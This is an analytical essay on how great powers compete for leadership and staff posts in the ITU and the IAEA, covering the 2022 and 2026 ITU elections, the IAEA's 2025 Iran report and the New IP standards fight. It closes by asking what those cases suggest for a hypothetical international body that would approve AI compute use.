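# Great-power contests over the leadership and staffing of international technical bodies, and what they suggest about a body that approves AI compute use

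## What does a secretariat do, and what would it mean for a state to capture it?

States use international technical bodies to jointly manage matters that cross borders and need specialist knowledge, such as radio spectrum, nuclear inspection and technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps the international register of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. In both bodies, the member states make the formal decisions, and a permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepares them and carries them out.

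Great powers compete to head these secretariats, place their nationals in them and chair the expert committees that work beside them. What they gain depends on how much the officials can decide for themselves. The officials' discretion would also matter in a proposed body that would decide which AI computing jobs may run on internationally monitored chips.

### How the bodies are built

All members of the IAEA meet once a year in a General Conference, and all 194 members of the ITU meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference. Each state has one vote. Conferences of that size cannot supervise daily work, so each organization also has a smaller governing body. The ITU Council has 48 seats, divided among five regions. Seats on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors depend on technical standing as well as geography. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members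 most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, and they cannot run for the next term in the same category. A leading nuclear power can therefore expect to keep its seat while most members rotate.

The head of an agency runs its secretariat. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval. The Director General hires the staff and works under the Board's control. At the ITU, by contrast, the member states elect both the Secretary-General and four senior colleagues: a deputy and the directors of the three bureaux for radio, standards and development.

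The last part is the expert committees. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has twelve part-time members, who approve the detailed rules for registering frequencies and hear appeals against the radio bureau. The ITU Constitution describes them as "custodians of an international public trust", and they must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. By contrast, governments and companies send the experts who draft standards in the ITU's standards committees, called study groups, and companies may supply the chairs.

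### One decision, from request to result

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects Iran's nuclear programme. The Board chose to publish the main papers, so outsiders can see who did what.

In November 2024 the IAEA's member states, acting through its Board, asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment, by spring 2025 at the latest, of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. The secretariat finished its report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on 31 May. The report drew on "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency", which left officials to judge how much weight to give a uranium sample, a satellite image or a foreign intelligence file. Officials also decided the report's scope. Iran objected within days, in the IAEA's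 *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the Board's resolution had mentioned two sites but the report covered four. It also complained that the main findings came from material supplied by Israel.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany then drafted a resolution, which the Board adopted on 12 June with 19 votes in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 members abstained. The governments that voted had no inspectors of their own in Iran, and the resolution relies heavily on the IAEA's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which has the same title. Its central finding concerns failures "as detailed in" the Director General's report, and another finding is based on his inability to give assurance that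 the programme was peaceful.

The Statute makes the Board dependent in this way by design. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether a breach has occurred and, if so, formally reports it to the UN Security Council. In this case the Board reserved the right to decide the timing and content of that formal report, and a year later it had still not done so.

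The decision was much harder to put into effect. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later in June 2025, and Iran then kept inspectors out of them. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that a further resolution that November prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on how inspections would resume. In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, regretting that Iran had still not remedied its breach (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The four Western governments were pressing for access again on 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The secretariat had a large part in what the Board came to believe about Iran, but very little power over what Iran did on its own territory.

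### Where officials have discretion

A secretariat's discretion is most visible in its drafting, as with the Iran report. Its discretion over agendas is harder to observe. The IAEA's Board adopts its own agenda and elects its own chair, but the office that services its meetings reports to the Director General, according to an archived IAEA page, *Offices Reporting to the Director General*.

The ITU's Radio Regulations Board publishes fuller minutes. Five papers arrived late for its March 2026 meeting, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Officials described the papers and reminded the board of the deadlines, and the elected members decided what to do. They took note of a Chinese and a French paper, both on items already on the agenda, and put off a Russian complaint about interference and two Iranian papers until the next meeting. Written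 rules left the officials little discretion, but officials who sort papers for a body with looser rules would have more.

Officials also see information that most governments do not. Under one set of IAEA safeguards procedures, inspectors may pass a state's industrial secrets only to the Director General and to staff the Director General has authorised, so whoever holds that post controls which officials see them. Reports to the Board circulate more widely, and they leak. Reuters described a confidential one in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), six days before the Board's 19 November session. Iran's Permanent Mission to the agency complained in 2021 that Western media always obtained such reports before the Board met. Governments on the Board receive the reports too, so a leak does not show that an official was responsible.

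A secretariat also manages the order of work. In 2014 the IAEA secretariat explained that it was steering inspections by technical objectives instead of carrying out activities mechanically, and it asked the Board only to take note (IAEA 2014). At the ITU, the director of the radio bureau told the March 2026 meeting that the bureau needed 14 months to process requests for satellite coordination, the procedure by which states avoid interference between their networks. The rules allow four months. One country had filed for 200,000 satellites, and a shortage of money had held up recruitment. Managers were considering temporarily moving engineers to the backlog, which risked delays elsewhere. The director attributed the delay to volume and staffing, not favouritism. But officials manage the queue, and an early place in it is valuable when the wait is this long.

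### The norm of the independent official

Officials are supposed to use this discretion only on the organisation's behalf. The principle goes back to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. According to *The Secretariat of the United Nations*, the League's staff were the first in an international organisation required to take instructions from their Secretary-General rather than from national governments.

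Article 100 of the United Nations Charter made the principle a treaty obligation for both staff and member states. The Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Each member state agrees to respect "the exclusively international character" of their responsibilities and not to try to influence how they carry them out. Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute contains both duties in nearly the same words and adds a duty to keep industrial secrets and other confidential information. The Director General also swears, in the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, not to accept instructions from any government. The ITU Constitution has matching clauses and forbids officials to hold a financial interest in telecommunications companies.

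The same treaties also give governments lawful ways to influence a secretariat. Only member states can propose candidates for the ITU's five elected posts, and each proposes its own nationals. A state whose national wins a post should refrain "as far as possible" from recalling that person between conferences, but it isn't banned from doing so. The IAEA must put competence first when it hires, but it must also give due regard to what each member contributes and to geographical distribution, the rule that staff should come from as wide a range of member states as possible.

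A UN Secretary-General quoted in *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* accepted that staff of a mainly political organisation face pressure from many quarters, and thought that governments had generally tried hard to respect Article 100. Since some pressure is expected, evidence of it does not by itself show that officials gave way.

### What counts as capture

Economists say a regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it should oversee. An international body's secretariat is captured when its work persistently serves one state or bloc against the body's mandate. A single bad decision is not capture, nor is work that complies with the treaty and also pleases a powerful member.

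An election victory is weak evidence of capture, though people often treat the two as the same. When an American defeated a Russian for the ITU's top post in 2022, the vote settled who would run the secretariat but not what difference that would make. A large group of nationals on the staff is also weak evidence. Americans held 98 of the IAEA's 1,136 regular professional posts in June 2025, more than any other nationality, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), but we can't tell from a headcount whose wishes they follow. Ordinary lobbying is also different from capture. Governments send officials data, arguments and complaints all the time, often openly. The IAEA, for example, circulated Iran's objections to every member because Iran asked it to. Lobbying becomes something worse when officials stop weighing the argument and just do what the sender wants.

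To show capture, an investigator would need evidence of three things together:

- the secretariat's decisions depart from the mandate;
- the departures favour one state or bloc;
- the decisions would have differed under other officials.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. Without it, an investigator could conclude that a secretariat has been captured when it is only obeying a governing body in which one bloc has the votes. Useful evidence would include a change in the secretariat's conduct after a new head takes over, unequal treatment of similar requests from different countries, or a draft that officials rewrote after a call from a national government.

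Iran's accusation against the 2025 report is a test case, and the public papers do not establish capture. The Board had asked for an assessment of "past and present outstanding issues" based on all available information, so the report's coverage of four sites and use of foreign intelligence arguably fell within its mandate. Iran can answer that the Board closed its consideration of the older issues in 2015. The report plainly helped the governments that drafted the resolution, which could suggest favouritism, but an accurate report on a state in breach would have helped them just as much. On whether other officials would have reported differently, Iran points to the agency's milder 2015 assessment, issued under an earlier Director General. But inspectors have since found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and this new evidence could explain the change without any change of loyalty.

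The test works less well for omissions and delays. If nobody schedules an inspection, or a filing sits in the queue for an extra year, there may be no decision to examine.

### Six levers

A state that wants influence over a secretariat has six levers:

- Choosing the head. The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General. ITU members elect the Secretary-General by secret ballot, and the winner needs a majority of the delegations present and eligible to vote.
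- Filling posts. Governments encourage their nationals to apply, and some pay for seconded or sponsored staff, who work in the secretariat at their own government's expense.
- Setting agendas. This covers what a governing body or committee discusses, when, and on the basis of whose draft.
- Seeing information. A government may learn of other states' secrets, or simply get early notice of a report.
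- Paying the bills. ITU members choose their own level of contribution, though larger payers can normally cut it by no more than 15 per cent at a time. At the IAEA the budget needs a two-thirds majority, so a little over a third of the votes can block it.
- Removing people. A government can recall its national, oppose a second term or press for a dismissal. It can also turn away inspectors: Iran has withdrawn its acceptance of several and calls this a sovereign right under its safeguards agreement.

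Unlike elections and budgets, a telephone call about a junior post or a quiet look at a file usually leaves no public record, so the available evidence probably understates those kinds of influence.

### A body that approves AI workloads

A compute-approval body would decide which AI workloads (computing jobs such as training a large model) may run on declared and monitored chips. No such body exists, so any account of its staff has to reason from precedent. The IAEA Statute is a partial precedent. A member that wants the agency's help with a nuclear project must explain the project's purpose and extent, and the agency may send experts to examine it. The Board considers feasibility, safety and fair distribution before approving the project. The agency may also examine a facility's design, but only to make sure that the facility will not serve a military purpose, meets safety standards and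 allows inspection. Officials of a compute-approval body would probably make such judgements far more often. They would sort workloads into categories, read developers' confidential plans, check that chips were running the declared job, and choose which application to take up first. A governing body that met a few times a year could review only a small part of this work. Where a few months matter commercially or militarily, officials could favour one country by taking its applications first, without refusing anyone.

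## Who fought over the ITU in 2022, and why was the result so lopsided?

In September 2022 the ITU's member states elected the United States' nominee, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as Secretary-General over Russia's nominee, Rashid Ismailov, by 139 votes to 25. China had no candidate. The outgoing Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese and could not run again after two four-year terms. Industry officials had expected Bogdan-Martin to win but were surprised by the size of her victory, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*.

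Bogdan-Martin had started her career in the US Commerce Department and then worked at the ITU for nearly 30 years. She already held one of the ITU's five elected posts, as director of the development bureau. Ismailov was a former deputy telecommunications minister of Russia. He had been an executive at Ericsson, Nokia and the Chinese company Huawei, according to The Independent's *US candidate to lead UN telecoms agency after US-Russia race*.

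### China's part in a Russian–American contest

Rivalry with China helps explain why the United States campaigned so hard. The Independent reports that American officials were eager to recapture the post amid allegations that Zhao had been too close to Beijing. President Biden endorsed Bogdan-Martin, as did leading members of Congress from both parties. Geoffrey Starks, a member of the US telecoms regulator who had travelled to the conference in Bucharest, called the resources the government had put into her campaign "truly impressive". Rob Frieden, a professor of telecommunications and law, told Communications Daily that losing the post might lead China to confront the United States at later ITU conferences. He thought China might also want to retaliate for American measures against its telecoms companies.

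Russia and China also both wanted governments to have more control over the internet. Since only governments vote at the ITU, a larger role for the agency would suit both countries. The United States and its allies wanted to keep a system in which companies, technical groups, civil society and governments cooperate. That system includes the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. Alexander (2026), a former US official who worked on the dispute for years, describes it from the American side in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*.

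Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on 28 June 2021, when they extended their countries' friendship treaty (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Holds a Video Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin*, 2021). Russia and China issued another on 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. According to excerpts quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS, the two governments rejected any limit on their sovereign right to regulate their own parts of the internet and said they were "interested in greater participation of the International Telecommunication Union" in these matters. Beijing therefore had a reason to prefer Ismailov, but the statement is not evidence that China voted for him.

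### How the ITU elects its leaders

Each member state has one vote, so the 170 delegations other than those of the United States and Russia decided the 2022 contest. A state loses its vote if it falls too far behind on its contributions, or if its delegation lacks credentials signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. According to the ITU's *Elections*, a guide to the 2026 procedure, governments can settle their arrears until one hour before the meeting where the vote is held. A campaign team therefore has reason to track which governments are in arrears as well as which are undecided.

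Delegations elect the Secretary-General first, then the deputy, and then the directors of the three bureaux, all by secret ballot. They learn the result of each stage before the next begins, so they can consider the winner's region when filling the remaining posts. If nobody has a majority after three ballots, the two leading candidates compete in a fourth. Blank and invalid ballots do not count towards the total, according to the ITU's account of the rules.

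Each region has a fixed number of seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. On the Council, Africa has 13 seats, Asia and Australasia 13, the Americas nine, Western Europe eight, and Eastern Europe and Northern Asia five. But the whole membership votes on every region's candidates, so a state with its neighbours' support can still lose its seat if members elsewhere vote against it.

In a Council election, a delegation can also support several candidates at once. The ITU's *الانتخابات*, the Arabic version of its full 2022 results, lists seven candidates for the five Council seats of Eastern Europe and Northern Asia. Together they received 840 votes, or about five from each delegation. A delegation could therefore vote for Russia without opposing any particular candidate, which was not possible in the contest between Bogdan-Martin and Ismailov.

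### How unusual the margin was

The ITU (2022) recorded 172 member states present and voting, with 83 votes needed to win. That is fewer than half of 172 because eight ballots were blank or invalid, leaving 164 votes for the two candidates. Bogdan-Martin took 85 per cent of the valid votes. If Russia voted for its own candidate, Ismailov, so did 24 other governments.

Contests for the top post are rare. The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022) dates the last one before 2022 to 2006, when Mali's candidate beat Germany's by 95 votes to 60. In 2018 Zhao ran unopposed and received 176 votes from 178 delegations, according to the ITU (2018). Other two-candidate ballots for the ITU's elected posts are a better guide to the normal margin.

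| Year | Post | Winner | Loser | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Secretary-General | Mali, 95 | Germany, 60 | 61% |
| 2018 | Deputy Secretary-General | United Kingdom, 113 | Burkina Faso, 65 | 63% |
| 2022 | Secretary-General | United States, 139 | Russia, 25 | 85% |
| 2022 | Development director, final round | Zimbabwe, 101 | Bahamas, 63 | 62% |
| 2026 | Deputy Secretary-General, final round | Bahrain, 90 | Bahamas, at most 87 | 51% |

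The delegations that elected Bogdan-Martin by a landslide in 2022 divided in the usual way over most of the other posts. Two of the other contests had three candidates. Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania became deputy with 105 votes, against 59 for South Korea's Chaesub Lee and 12 for Samoa's Gisa Fuatai Purcell. Seizo Onoe of Japan became standardization director with 93 votes, only 52 per cent of the total, against 65 for a Tunisian and 21 for a German.

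### What the candidates offered

Their platforms were hard to tell apart, and both promised to bring the internet to the large part of the world's population still without access. After her victory, Bogdan-Martin spoke of "affordable, trusted, and meaningful connectivity" and listed escalating conflicts, climate change, food security and gender inequality among the world's problems. Her campaign relied on her record inside the agency. Emily Taylor of the think tank Chatham House described her to The Record as "a known quantity, a deeply-respected career ITU person".

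Ismailov campaigned for a "human-centric" internet, according to a headline listed in 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*. The Record found his brochure purposely bland and free of politics. The American, British and Russian governments wanted the election to be about their competing visions of internet governance, but neither candidate's main promise depended on that dispute.

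Until the last days of the campaign, both sides mostly avoided attacking each other in public, and the American campaign did not explicitly criticise the invasion. Romania, which was hosting the conference, then withdrew 14 visas from members of the Russian delegation, whom it called a threat to national security. More than half of the delegation still attended. A week before the vote, Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, blamed a conspiracy led by Washington and accused Bogdan-Martin of being ready to push Western interests in the ITU at the expense of everyone else.

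### Why so few states voted for Ismailov

The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation, and the evidence for it is good. Britain's ambassador in Geneva, Simon Manley, said before the vote that it was not the right moment to elect Russians to top posts. Votes on other Russian candidates suggest that many governments agreed. A Russian won a seat on the Radio Regulations Board in 2014, and another, Nikolay Varlamov, won one in 2018 (ITU, *PP18 Elections*, 2018). Varlamov ran again in 2022, after the invasion, and lost with 57 votes. Russia also lost its bid for a Council seat, with 73 votes. Its ally Belarus, from whose territory Russian troops had entered Ukraine, received 44.

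This before-and-after comparison is imperfect because Varlamov faced different opponents each time. But Russia has also lost elections elsewhere in the UN system. EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026), citing Reuters, mentions failed bids for the Human Rights Council in 2023 and a World Health Organization board seat in 2025. Neither body deals with telecoms, so a general reluctance to elect Russia fits the pattern better than a dispute specific to the ITU.

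But the war alone does not explain why Ismailov did so much worse than Russia did in the Council election. At least 48 delegations supported Russia for the Council without voting for him. At most eight of them cast blank ballots, and a few others may have missed the vote for Secretary-General, so probably about 30 voted for the American. Some may have been willing to have Russia as one of 48 Council members but not to let a Russian run the secretariat. Others may have had votes to spare for the Council.

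Bogdan-Martin's career probably helped her with those governments, because they could vote for her as an ITU insider rather than as an American. Anthony Rutkowski, a former adviser to two Secretaries-General, compared her in Communications Daily with Gerald Gross, the American whom members elected in 1959. Gross had also spent years in a senior elected post, and in Rutkowski's view Russia was a similar kind of pariah then.

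Experience does not usually produce a landslide, however. Bogdan-Martin had already worked at the ITU for more than two decades when she ran for development director in 2018. She won 95 votes, or 54 per cent, against 66 and 16 for two African opponents (ITU, 2018). Her four years as director may have improved her reputation, but other sitting officials have done badly. Chaesub Lee was the serving standardization director, easily re-elected in 2018, when he lost the 2022 contest for deputy by 46 votes.

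The effect of the campaigns is harder to judge. The Americans put more effort into theirs than a routine UN election requires, and Zakharova's attack may have cost Ismailov some votes. The Record considers this possible but notes that few delegates discuss their votes or their reasons. Nobody published a reliable count of promised votes from before the attack, so the final result has no baseline. The withdrawn visas probably mattered little, since Ismailov's team could still hold its reception and meet other delegations.

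Internet governance is the weakest of the explanations. If governments had mainly been voting against state control of the internet, China should have done badly too. But China won a Council seat in 2022 with 135 votes, and its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, Cheng Jianjun, won with 123. Although China took the last available seat in its region in both elections, it received nearly twice as many Council votes as Russia, which held much the same view of the internet. Still, a Council seat gives a state less say over the agency than the top post does, so some governments may have accepted China on the Council while opposing its view of the internet.

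Many governments seem to have voted against a Russian and found this particular American easy to accept. The result was not clearly a vote of confidence in the United States. In the Council election for the Americas, where nine countries ran for nine seats, the United States received 159 votes and Cuba 161.

### What a secret ballot hides

The published totals do not show how each government voted. China may have supported Ismailov, supported Bogdan-Martin or left its ballot blank. Robert Collett, a former British diplomat, pointed out in The Record that about 30 countries regularly vote the same way at the UN, and concluded that Russia had failed to mobilise even its usual partners. Ismailov's 25 votes support that conclusion, but Collett was comparing a secret ballot with mostly public votes, and a government that sides with Russia in public might vote differently when Moscow cannot check.

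Secrecy also hides bargains. Governments can promise each other support across several elections, but neither can verify afterwards that the other kept its word. Secrecy protects small states from pressure by great powers, but because of it we can't tell from the ITU figures how many votes came from conviction and how many from a trade.

### Doha, November 2026

Four years later, Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed. The United States had nominated her again, this time under President Trump, and on 12 November 2026 she won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The total is weak evidence of how governments rated her or the United States, because Zhao, a Chinese incumbent, did slightly better when he ran unopposed in 2018.

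The contest for deputy was much closer, and neither the United States, Russia nor China had a candidate in it. Carlos Baigorri, the head of Brazil's telecoms regulator, led Adel Darwish of Bahrain by 56 votes to 54 in earlier voting, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). Some of Baigorri's supporters then moved to Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, and Baigorri fell to 51, three votes short of reaching the final ballot. Darwish, who had run the ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020, beat Bereaux with 90 of the 177 votes. A great power that can influence a handful of governments could decide a race this close, which it could not have done in 2022.

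Onoe kept the standardization bureau, and Eric Fournier of France took over the radio bureau. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as director of the development bureau, so no African now holds any of the five posts. Alexander writes that the results leave democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership. Four of the five officials come from democracies, but the fifth is from Bahrain, a monarchy in which the king holds most of the power. Alexander also sees the elections as a rare case of the Trump administration and Europe working together, and thinks that open battles over internet governance at the ITU are fading.

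On 16 November, Russia again failed to win seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. It received 72 votes for the Council, one fewer than in 2022, and Varlamov received 58 for the Board, one more than in 2022. Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania again took the region's five Council seats. Ukraine's ambassador in Geneva said that Russia would stay isolated unless it stopped its aggression, according to Reuters, as quoted by EconoTimes.

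Russia's isolation has limits, though. Well over a third of the delegations still voted for it in the Council election, and its support did not shrink in four years of war. In the Board election, Varlamov finished only 12 votes behind Rizat Nurshabekov of Kazakhstan, who took the region's second seat with 70, and the gap between them was 19 in 2022. A slightly different field of candidates could put a Russian back on the Board, even if opinion about the war stayed the same.

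China won seats on both the Council and the Board. It has sat on the Council continuously since 1972, according to *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Cheng won a second term on the Board. The United States also has a seat on each body for the next four years. China has no national in the five elected posts, but it is still represented on the Council, where members oversee the secretariat, and on the Board, where experts settle radio disputes.

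### What the Radio Regulations Board decides

The ITU's radio bureau applies the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs the use of frequencies and satellite orbits. Where the treaty is unclear or leaves gaps, the Board approves Rules of Procedure that turn the bureau's practice into general rules. These rules can matter more than a decision in a single dispute because the bureau then applies them to other countries' requests.

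The Board considers appeals against the bureau, reports of harmful interference (such as one country's transmissions disrupting another's satellites), and complaints that a state has broken the rules. It can refer problems beyond its powers to the ITU's radiocommunication conferences, where member states negotiate. Alexander notes that the Board's decisions affect commercial and national security infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

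The rules limit how much one country can gain from the Board. Each state may nominate only one candidate, and no member may have the same nationality as the director of the radio bureau, so no French national can sit on the Board while Fournier is director. Members also stay out of their own country's cases. A Russian member could not have ruled on interference complaints involving Russia, but could have helped write the general rules and judge disputes between other countries.

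Cheng is now the Board's vice-chair and is due to become its chair in 2027. His promotion follows from the Board's working rules, according to Xinhua, and is not a new vote of confidence in China. The same report nonetheless presents it as recognition of his impartiality and of China's role in managing the radio spectrum. He did have to keep his seat to become chair, and he had won it in 2022 by only seven votes over an Indonesian candidate. As chair he will still have no part in China's own cases, so he will probably have the most influence over how the Board handles its meetings and agrees its general rules.

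## Did holding the ITU's top post change what the ITU did?

Houlin Zhao of China led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States took over in January 2023. Zhao's critics accused him of using the post to help China. They cited his public defence of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the ITU's hiring of Chinese nationals, its handling of Chinese proposals for technical standards, and its cooperation agreements on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

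A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether they were right, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American measures against Huawei and the AI boom all changed what governments wanted from the ITU in the same years. It is more useful to ask, for each outcome, whether the head, the staff or the member states produced it.

### How much of the ITU the Secretary-General runs

The Secretary-General runs only the General Secretariat, one of the four largely autonomous bodies that make up the ITU, as Anthony Rutkowski explains in CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin*. Elected directors run the other three, and South Korea's Chaesub Lee headed the standards bureau throughout Zhao's two terms. Rutkowski adds that a Secretary-General can still coordinate the whole organisation and decide where resources go.

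Under the ITU Convention, the Secretary-General also makes the final decision on hiring and dismissing staff in the bureaux, which are outside the General Secretariat. Each bureau's director chooses its staff, but the Secretary-General makes the appointments.

### Huawei, the Belt and Road, and hiring

In early 2019 the United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. That April, Zhao told reporters in Geneva that there was no proof yet against the company's equipment, and that the accusations had more to do with politics and trade. He said he wanted Huawei to have the same chance to bid for contracts as its competitors, and that governments could act if they later found something wrong.

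Zhao needed nobody's permission to say this, but a more cautious secretary-general would not have taken a side in a dispute between his own country and another member state. The ITU does not decide whose equipment a country buys, and the following year Britain still ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

The Belt and Road agreements are weaker evidence. China sought them with many UN bodies, and the UN Development Programme signed one in 2016 under Helen Clark of New Zealand. Since an agency without a Chinese head did much the same thing, Zhao's nationality isn't needed to explain the ITU's decision. The charge would be stronger if the ITU had promised China more than other agencies did, or had moved money to Belt and Road projects from work that members had asked for.

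As for hiring, a rise in Chinese staff would fit the accusation, but also an ordinary effort to improve geographical distribution. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know whether Zhao passed over stronger candidates and whether the people he appointed handled matters in which China had a stake. The ITU doesn't publish the shortlists needed to check the first point.

### New IP: what Huawei and its partners wanted

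The best-documented of the Chinese proposals is New IP, a plan to develop new basic rules for computer networks. The existing rules, the Internet Protocol and related protocols, determine how computers address data and pass it to each other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body open to any engineer, maintains these rules.

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology brought a paper called "New IP, Shaping Future Network" to the advisory group that helps plan the ITU's standards work. According to ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, they wanted the group to consider recommending that the ITU take a leading role in designing a future network from the top down, with a new set of protocols. The recommendation would then have gone to the next World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly,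 where member states set the work programme for standards.

The sponsors argued that the existing protocols had inherent shortcomings and would not serve future uses. ETNO partly agreed, since virtual and augmented reality, for example, need a faster response than current networks can easily provide. But the IETF was already working on some of these needs, and ETNO regarded the internet's decentralised design as an advantage. It also pointed out that developing internet protocols had never been part of the ITU's remit.

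Other critics were more worried about state power. Pollock and Taylor (2021), in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, warned that New IP would not be compatible with the existing internet and could build surveillance into the network. They also wrote that the proposals contained many broad goals and few technical details, which makes the surveillance charge hard to assess. It was much clearer that the sponsors planned to move decisions about internet protocols from an open engineering body to an agency where governments vote.

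An ITU-approved standard would have given Chinese manufacturers a selling point in countries that follow the ITU's recommendations. It would also have given them a useful argument in trade disputes, because World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base technical regulations on international standards. Those rules allow exceptions, including for national security, so Pollock and Taylor go too far when they say that the rules would have made it unlawful to ban equipment built to an ITU standard.

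### How New IP moved through the ITU and failed

The sponsors next took the idea to two of the study groups that draft the ITU's standards: Study Group 11, which deals with signalling and protocols, and Study Group 13, which deals with future networks. In February 2020 Study Group 13 received *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020), a paper by China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei. According to slides from the engineering association IEEE (2020), New IP was supposed to serve the future uses that an earlier ITU group on the networks of 2030 had given as examples.

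The project quickly met opposition. The IETF wrote formally to the advisory group in March 2020, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, published a critical analysis in April. The sponsors later renamed the project "future vertical communication networks". They asked the study groups to create new "Questions", the ITU's term for a standing topic with its own team of experts. A Question would have given the project an official place in the work programme and regular meetings at which to develop a protocol, though it would not have approved one.

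The United States and Canada submitted written responses before Study Group 11's decisive meeting, according to the ITU's list of contributions (2020). On the other side, Huawei's German subsidiary and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications joined Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom in explaining the proposed Questions.

The meeting took place online on 18 December 2020, with 116 delegates from 34 countries. According to ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020), the delegates could not agree on the text of the two new Questions or on whether to create them. They also could not agree to consult the member states, which the rules allowed as a next step, or to keep discussing the subject in that study period. The chairman's offer to ask the IETF's working groups about a joint brainstorming session did not win support either.

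Study Group 13 reached the same result that week, according to *Status update ITU discussions* (Hogewoning, 2021). Hogewoning worked for RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia and had itself opposed the plan. The other opponents included the European Commission and all 27 EU members, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, the telecom operators' association ETNO and the mobile operators' association GSMA. Hogewoning found little support for the plan beyond the small group that had originally proposed it, and considered the topic effectively closed.

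Many of these opponents had their own interests to protect. The IETF would have lost work to the ITU, and American equipment makers competed with Huawei. In *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*, their trade association, TIA, called the plan duplicative and harmful to global industry. But European operators also opposed it, and many of them were Huawei's customers, so commercial rivalry does not explain the whole coalition.

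Zhao does not appear in the ITU's summary of the December meeting. Under the consensus rule, he could not have pushed the Questions through against such broad opposition, so their failure does not show that he was impartial. A Secretary-General who wanted to help could have praised the idea in speeches or encouraged governments to support it without this appearing in the meeting's records.

Chinese experts also already held many posts in the ITU's standards sector, but New IP still failed. Pollock and Taylor counted a Chinese chair or vice-chair in 10 of the sector's 11 working groups in April 2021, along with 87 Chinese rapporteurs, who lead the work on particular Questions. Bruce Gracie of Ericsson Canada, a competitor of Huawei, chaired the advisory group that first heard the proposal, including its January 2021 meeting (ITU, 2021).

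### Facial recognition: proposals with fewer opponents

Chinese companies had an easier time with standards for surveillance technology. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ITU study groups had already approved some related standards from Chinese companies. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into its own rules, but developing countries often adopt them as policy. The companies could therefore hope to shape the markets where they sold cameras and software.

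The procedure was broadly the same as for New IP, but there was a difference in who came to object. New IP threatened the whole internet industry, which sent people to stop it. A specialist at the human rights group Article 19 told the Financial Times that ITU standards meetings had almost no experts on human rights or data protection.

When a body decides by consensus, a draft can pass because nobody in the room has the time or knowledge to oppose it. Long-serving participants told Pollock and Taylor anonymously that Chinese delegates sent working groups so many papers that some got through despite reservations. Anonymous complaints from competitors call for some caution, but submitting that many papers would work under a head of any nationality. The companies' persistence and their rivals' absence explain the progress of the surveillance standards better than Zhao's post does.

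### Bogdan-Martin's first term

Bogdan-Martin's clearest effect has been on management. Fiona Alexander, the former US official, credits her with a budget surplus and attributes it to tighter spending controls and savings from AI translation. The secretariat now uses a translation system trained on ITU documents in the organisation's six official languages, and it is testing AI interpretation outside formal meetings. According to the ITU (2026), Council members supported this but wanted the tools to complement human staff, not replace them. The head can introduce such tools within any limits the governing body sets.

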